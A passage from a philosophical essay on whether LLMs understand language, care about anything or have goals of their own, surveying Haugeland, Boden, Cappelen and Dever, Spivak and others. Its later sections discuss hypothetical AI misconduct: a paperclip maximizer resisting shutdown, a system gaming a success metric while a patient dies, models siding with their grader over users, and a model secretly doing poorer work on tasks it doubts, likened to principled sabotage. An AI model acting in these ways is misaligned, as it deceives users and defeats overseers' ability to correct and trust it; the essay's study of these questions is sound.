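He treats feelings differently, doubting that anyone could meaningfully test whether a machine's are real. He thinks LLMs show for the first time that language can be understood without emotion or embodiment. But this claim assumes the additive view. If Haugeland is right that understanding depends on caring, and no test can detect caring, then tests of understanding don't settle whether a machine understands either. LaMDA showed only that a machine can perform as if it understands without having emotions, which Lemelin doesn't dispute.

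Agüera y Arcas also concedes that LaMDA was bullshitting when it named Crete as its favourite island. He cites the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit by its "indifference to how things really are", which is very close to what Haugeland called not giving a damn. Agüera y Arcas blames the training, which rewarded sensible and specific answers even on subjects where LaMDA had no opinion to report. On his account, the indifference has a cause that engineers could change, whereas Lemelin calls the indifference of LLMs "constitutive".

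Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, approach the question through reference. They first defend the idea that LLMs are like libraries or photocopiers, which pass on meaning that people have put into words. A photocopy of a Shakespeare biography refers to Shakespeare because of the page it came from, even if someone made the copy by accident. They argue that a wholly new sentence from an LLM can also inherit its meaning, provided the model is sensitive to what made its training text intelligible.

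They then present a case that the library comparison does not explain well. They asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to choose a historical figure, give that person an unrelated, invented name and state facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, served on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, though presumably nobody had used it for him before.

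The reference might have come from the people who gave feedback during training, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without such feedback could refer in the same way. If it came from the developers, an identical model built by another team only to measure the probability of sentences would produce meaningless text, which seems odd. It could have come from the user, but a randomly generated prompt might happen to contain the same request. Lederman and Mahowald regard the reader as the most promising source, but a reader could equally find meaning in letters that the wind had drawn in sand.

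It would be simpler to say that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if crediting it with them, and with rationality, explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who gives this theory some credence should become more confident that LLMs have such states, though they don't claim that the theory is correct.

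Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) draw the opposite conclusion in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that literal meaning requires certain kinds of intention, which LLMs can't plausibly have. Their argument doesn't involve caring, so a sceptic about LLMs doesn't need to rely on Haugeland. The example of a photocopier suggests, though, that a machine can print meaningful words without having intentions, as long as someone earlier in the process had them.

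Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion is compatible with Haugeland's, because they leave open whether LLMs have semantic understanding. They also say that rabbits and spiders have beliefs and desires. Interpretationism belongs with Haugeland's first and least demanding holism, and he would have called the beliefs and desires attributed on that basis ersatz. But his defenders then have to explain what a system with beliefs, desires and intentions would still lack when it reads about a wet raincoat.

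Behaviour isn't the only evidence. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, review research on what happens inside the models. They define understanding as grasping connections, and divide it into three tiers:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects different appearances of one thing. Researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in descriptions, in several languages and in pictures. When they forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model said that it was the bridge.
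- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects facts and keeps track of changes. Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, developed an internal record of the board. When researchers altered the record, it chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.
- **Principled understanding** replaces separate facts with a rule. A tiny model learning addition on a loop of 113 numbers first memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, it began to solve problems it had never seen, because it had learned to treat the numbers as rotations around a circle.

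These results are strong evidence against the idea that LLMs only match surface patterns. But Beckmann and Queloz stress that two of the three come from toy systems, and the interpretation of Othello-GPT is disputed. Browning thinks the model determined what was on a square through a convoluted set of conditions about the surrounding pieces. Beckmann and Queloz accept that it used such piecemeal rules, but they describe them as working alongside the record of the board.

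This provides a well-developed alternative to Haugeland's first premise, but it doesn't refute him, because he never claimed that machines lacked internal structure. If understanding is grasping connections, a model that connects betrayal with shame, and shame with a clumsy apology, understands something about the story whether or not it cares. Many epistemologists define understanding in roughly this way, so Haugeland's followers can't treat caring as an obvious part of the word's meaning.

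### Could anyone test the transformative view?

Lemelin writes of LLMs' "demonstrated indifference" to the stakes of what they say, and in a footnote he cites a mother's lawsuit alleging that a chatbot led her son to kill himself. If conduct like this demonstrates indifference, consistently careful conduct should count as evidence against it. If indifference is instead part of what an LLM is, no conduct could be evidence for or against it, and Lemelin can't use the lawsuit to support his claim.

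Looking inside the models doesn't obviously help. If researchers found that people and LLMs resolve the pronoun in the raincoat sentence by very similar steps, an additive theorist would welcome the result, but Lemelin could say that the steps belong to different abilities because only the human ability is part of a life. If the steps turned out to be different, the additive theorist would return to the aeroplane example.

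Beckmann and Queloz do report a difference between LLMs and people that Haugeland's later work might lead one to expect. LLMs run many mechanisms at once, some principled and some shallow, and the shallow ones can outweigh the principled ones. One model contained a circuit that handled the logic of syllogisms correctly, yet the model was less likely to accept a valid syllogism when the premises were silly. People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people can also override them and look for a few principles that explain a lot. Much of what Haugeland meant by commitment is holding oneself to a standard when an easier answer is available. So one could predict that systems without commitment will go on mixing good reasoning with bad. Engineers might falsify that prediction with better training, but few of Haugeland's defenders would then agree that the system had started to care.

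People who have lost the capacity to care might provide a better test than machines. If patients like the retired judge followed plots and explained motives as well as they did before their illness, comprehension would look separable from caring, as the additive view predicts. If they could still parse sentences but not tell which remarks were important, the transformative view would gain some support. Its defenders could say that even these patients keep the underlying structure of care. But then the view would no longer predict anything about how people read, and the case for it would have to rest on Heidegger's account of what it is to have a world. Anyone who doesn't already accept that account would have little reason to stop saying that LLMs understand the raincoat sentence.

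## Can an AI system care, or have goals of its own?

The argument's third premise, that LLMs are not concerned with who they are, is harder to assess now that people give AI systems long tasks and the systems look for ways around obstacles.

Someone who asks whether an AI system wants anything could be asking whether it behaves as if it were pursuing a goal, whether the goal is its own and not just its user's or designer's, or whether it has something at stake, so that failing would be bad for it. Even a person can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. A conscript digging a trench under fire has a great deal at stake, but the goal is his officer's. A bored train passenger who decides to count red cars has a goal of her own and almost nothing at stake in it. Haugeland's "giving a damn" is a demanding form of having something at stake, because what a person stands to lose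 is who he or she is.

Even very simple things can behave as if they had goals. In the comments on Conscious Entities' *meh bots* (2018), a blog post about whether robots care, one reader called a robot vacuum's return to its power outlet "exactly analogous" to human hunger. Another replied that one could equally say a rock tumbling downhill desires to reach the bottom. Unlike the rock, the vacuum will go around a chair to reach the outlet, but this doesn't show that it would mind running out of power.

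### Boden's reassurance

The blog post was a reply to Margaret Boden (1936–2025), a British philosopher and cognitive scientist who argued that robots won't take over because they couldn't care less. Her essay *Robot says*, for the magazine Aeon, compares AI systems to John Marcher, a character in a Henry James novella. Marcher learns that nobody has ever really mattered to him, not even the friend he has treated considerately for years. Boden writes that this sets him apart from other people, but not from AI systems, "for which nothing matters".

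Boden had adapted the essay from a lecture at Cambridge. In the lecture's abstract, *Public Lecture by Professor Margaret Boden* (2018), she argues that people care because they have needs, and that they accept individual goals only in relation to those needs. Computers have no needs, she says, and therefore no real goals. The abstract refers to the psychologist Abraham Maslow's work on needs and doesn't mention Haugeland. He argued that machines had no personality, which is a claim about who they are rather than what they need.

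Needs are not enough for caring, since a houseplant needs water but doesn't care whether it gets any. Needs may not be necessary either. David Silbersweig, a psychiatrist whose reply appears in the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Robots won't take over the world because of their lack of emotions*, accepted Boden's contrast between human drives and programmed goals. He thought a complex machine might still develop meaningful subjectivity, though he admitted verifying it would be a problem.

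Even if Boden is right about needs, her conclusion about robots doesn't follow. She wrote that robots "certainly won't want to" take over, and that a computer's goals are "empty of feeling", according to The New York Times' *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025). But a system can do harm in pursuit of a goal it doesn't care about. Conscious Entities gives the example of a self-driving car that avoids collisions by forcing everyone else off the road. In *Who cares about a computation?* (2026), the mathematician David Spivak imagines a computer in charge of a patient, with success defined as detecting a heartbeat. The computer could meet that definition by installing a machine that plays heartbeat sounds while the patient dies.

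Boden half conceded the point in an interview later in 2018, *Thinking intelligently about artificial intelligence* (Boden, 2018). She says that robots don't want anything and "do what they are designed to do", but adds that they might find solutions to our problems "which don't suit us". Her argument counts against stories in which robots rebel out of ambition or resentment, but it doesn't show that a competent, indifferent system would be safe.

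In *Care at the Edge of Automation* (2025), an essay for the Topos Institute, the philosopher B. Scot Rousse finds the same indifference alarming. He discusses the paperclip maximizer, Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI that converts the whole planet, people included, into paperclips because its only goal is to make them. Rousse calls it a monster because it is impervious to the question of why its goal matters, or for whose sake anyone should pursue it. Such a machine wouldn't resent its orders, but it might still resist being switched off, because then it couldn't make more paperclips.

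### Cappelen and Dever on what LLMs lack

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reject the premise that LLMs have no real goals. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions, and argue that it is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. Answering a question requires understanding it, they say, and anything that understands also has beliefs, desires and plans.

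Critics usually respond that LLMs lack some feature an agent must have. Cappelen and Dever call this exchange a "Game of Lacks". A defender of LLMs can reply that agents don't need the feature, or that LLMs have it. One way to defend the second reply is to argue that LLMs are agents, so they must have whatever features agents need. Suppose detectives have good evidence that Smith shot Jones, and a sceptic objects that the killer must have owned a gun and Smith doesn't own one. If the evidence is a signed confession, and the sceptic knows only that most people in the area have no gun, the detectives should conclude that Smith owns a gun. If a careful search has turned up no gun and Smith's only known motive is a debt, they should start to doubt that he did it.

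Cappelen and Dever discuss eight things that AI systems allegedly lack, including a body, pleasure and wellbeing. Caring in Haugeland's sense isn't one of them, but one can apply their method to it. A critic might argue that goals require caring and ChatGPT doesn't care, so it has no goals. Someone who agrees that goals require caring could instead argue that ChatGPT has goals, so it must care. But "goal" has two meanings in this reversed argument. People can readily observe that ChatGPT behaves as if it had goals, but nobody thinks this requires caring, since robot vacuums do the same without caring. If "goal" means something more than this, it is more plausible that goals require caring, but also more doubtful that ChatGPT has any.

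Cappelen and Dever offer an account of how an LLM could come to have aims that its designers never gave it. Philosophers usually recognise two sources of aims. A heart has the aim of circulating blood because natural selection favoured hearts that did so, and an orange juicer has the aim of extracting juice because its designers intended it. Neither source fits ChatGPT well, because it has no ancestors or genes, and its designers don't choose the network's final settings, which result from training on more text than anyone could survey. Cappelen and Dever therefore propose a third source, developmental history. During training, settings that score well persist while those that score badly fade. They consider it unacceptably anthropocentric to say that feedback from evolution can create aims but feedback from training can't.

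Cappelen and Dever use this account to argue that ChatGPT aims at truth, because it was trained on the writing of millions of people who were mostly trying to say true things. The philosopher Emma Borg objects that LLMs follow a norm of plausibility, since they mix falsehoods with truths and invent evidence for both. Cappelen and Dever answer that people are also biased and irrational, but we still say they aim at truth.

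A machine's developmental history is a good reason to think that its goals can be more than its designers' goals, but it doesn't establish that the machine has anything at stake. A heart has the aim of circulating blood in this same sense, without wanting to do so. The history also doesn't settle which aim a system has. Training that rewards true answers also rewards answers that look true to whoever scores them, which matters a lot when the two differ.

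They also discuss the objection that desire requires pleasure, which LLMs can't feel. Their best reply is that people can desire things without pleasure. Dever, for example, wants to run yet another 50-kilometre race, but takes no pleasure in the thought of having done it. They also suggest treating pleasure as a state that motivates action, or else accepting that desire requires pleasure and concluding that LLMs feel pleasure because they have desires. The race example answers the objection about pleasure but not Haugeland's objection, because he didn't think caring was a feeling. A runner who gets no pleasure from races could still have staked a great deal on being a runner.

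The objection about wellbeing comes closest to Haugeland's. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn suggest that "nothing is good or bad for" LLMs. Cappelen and Dever respond that LLMs have goals, some persistent, such as answering users helpfully, and others more transient. If those goals can be thwarted, perhaps things can go better or worse for an LLM. On some theories of wellbeing, getting what you want is good for you, whatever it is, and a defender of those theories needs little further argument to reach that conclusion. But few people would say that a chess program is worse off when it loses, even though it has failed in its goal.

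### Could selection make computers give a damn?

Chris Tessone, writing as a master's student in philosophy, agrees with Haugeland that existing machines don't give a damn, but doesn't accept that they never could. In *Heidegger's Bots* (Epoché Magazine, 2023), he argues that computers don't care where their next hour of electricity will come from and don't contemplate being switched off. He says they don't understand that things run out and people die, and he follows Heidegger in taking this understanding to be the source of human responsibility.

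Tessone suggests that "with enough time, we might make computers give a damn" through artificial selection, the method pigeon breeders use. Nobody designed human intelligence, he says, and nobody understands it well enough to copy it into software. But engineers already keep and modify the programs that work best, so software evolves as well as being designed. He proposes selecting models that cope with interconnected situations, recognise that resources and lives are finite, and connect future possibilities to their history.

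He admits that the responsibility of current systems may be an illusion. A driverless car that brakes for an obstacle appears responsible, and he thinks this appearance is useful because it keeps people safer. But this raises a difficulty for his proposal, because breeders can select only for what they can detect. If one model cares about pedestrians and another brakes just as reliably without caring, selecting for good braking will not favour the first.

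This difficulty is serious, but it can't be decisive, because natural selection also works through what organisms do, and it produced people who care about things. We still need to explain why caring would be a better way of producing the behaviour than some simpler substitute.

Spivak's suggested explanation is that hunger and worry are insistent, and usually the only way to stop them is to change something in the world. Organisms that could easily switch off such signals, or whose signals were wrong, tended not to persist. He imagines an AI responsible for the servers it runs on. For it to care about the servers, and not just track their condition, their deterioration would have to bother it, and repairing them would have to be the easiest way to stop being bothered. Spivak says he doesn't know how to specify this, but he bets that somebody will eventually build such a machine.

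His account also gives a reason to doubt that current training methods select for caring. Like the computer with the dying patient, a model in training can often score well on a measure without achieving what the measure is for.

### Two hard cases

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. Suppose researchers took copies of a model from different stages of this training and taught each copy that its grader gave high scores for one thing while its users wanted another. Suppose also that the later copies sided more with the grader.

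That result would bear on whether a model can have a goal of its own. A fixed habit of writing a certain kind of answer wouldn't easily explain it, since the copies would be acting on what they had just learned about the grader. As far as the copies knew, pleasing the grader also wouldn't be what the users wanted. By Cappelen and Dever's account of aims, the goal would belong to the model, though the aim they had in mind was truth.

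It wouldn't look like commitment, though, which for Haugeland involves holding oneself to a standard and being ready to revise that standard if it fails. A student committed to mathematics, unlike one who cared only about marks, would tell the teacher about a wrong answer that had been marked right. Similarly, one sign of commitment in a model would be that it reported the grader's mistakes when they were in its favour, including in kinds of work where nobody had trained it to. This wouldn't be conclusive, because training in honesty might generalise that widely. But coming from training doesn't in itself disqualify a disposition from being a commitment, since human commitments come from upbringing and training too. A doctor who learned at medical school not to lie to patients can still be committed to honesty.

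It would look more like conscience if a model wrote down ethical doubts about some tasks while working through them, and then did poorer work on those tasks without telling the user. Secrecy doesn't rule out commitment, even though one might expect a committed agent to refuse openly and take responsibility for refusing. A factory worker in an occupied country who secretly makes faulty shells may be deeply committed.

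Seeing what changed the model's behaviour would be more informative. If its work got worse whenever certain words appeared in the instructions, and improved when the same task was reworded, a trained association would explain it. If the model treated a task the same way however it was worded, did better work once it had good evidence that the task was harmless, and could be argued out of a principle that led to absurd results, it would be doing much of what Haugeland meant by commitment.

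Passing such tests would not show that the model had anything to lose. Spivak suggests an arrangement in which an LLM would permanently lose all its weights (the numbers set by training) if it failed to look after its servers. But that loss would be bad for the model only if it already had a stake in continuing. Retraining may be a better analogue of what Haugeland meant by death, since it can end a settled way of acting while the system keeps running. Nobody has shown that this matters to any model. Output claiming that it does would be weak evidence, because LLMs are trained on a great deal of human writing about loss.

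### What to leave to people who care

Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist who wrote one of the best-known early AI language programs, focuses less on whether machines could ever care than on what people should do while they don't. He was replying to Evgeny Morozov, who argued in Boston Review (2024) that AI's founders had equated intelligence with pursuing goals and neglected play, boredom and curiosity. In his contribution to the forum, *The AI We Deserve* (2024), Winograd objects that Morozov leaves out care, which he says is not a kind of intelligence. He quotes Haugeland's line that computers don't give a damn and says it is just as true of LLMs as of GOFAI, though he doesn't argue for this. He thinks a world full of playful machines that don't care would be no better than a world full of efficient ones.

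Winograd compares AI to a bureaucracy, in which an official can understand your concern and still tell you that the rules leave no choice. He writes that the system doesn't give a damn, and that its designers meant it not to. He wants computers to support people's concern for one another instead of replacing it. In the 1980s he and Fernando Flores designed the Coordinator, a messaging program in which workers marked each message as, for example, a request or a promise. Winograd says they meant it to make people explicit about their commitments. In his slides for a later talk, *What's up with AI*, Winograd (2025) lists ten supposed differences between humans and computers, from consciousness to autonomy, and then adds care. He also lists "abandoning responsibility" as a problem with current AI, which is close to Smith's fear of relying on reckoning where a situation calls for judgment.

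The comparison with bureaucracy supports Winograd's argument less than he suggests. Officials follow rules partly so that a person's benefits don't depend on whether the clerk likes them, and a clerk who cares may care most about relatives. The unhelpful official is also human and presumably capable of caring, so keeping people in charge would not have helped unless the rules had let them act on their concern.

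Rousse puts the practical question more usefully by asking which tasks are worth automating. He says this question has no technical answer because it depends on what people care about. Boden similarly thought AI unsuitable wherever relationships between people should be crucial, and added that cultures disagree about where that is. Rousse draws on Patricia Benner, an expert on nursing who put care at the centre of the job. Even within nursing, some tasks might be worth automating and others not. Software that filled in a nurse's charts could give her more time with patients, even though it cared about none of them. If the hospital then used the time saved to cut the number of nurses, and gave frightened patients a chatbot to talk to at night, the patients might be well informed but have nobody there who cared about them.
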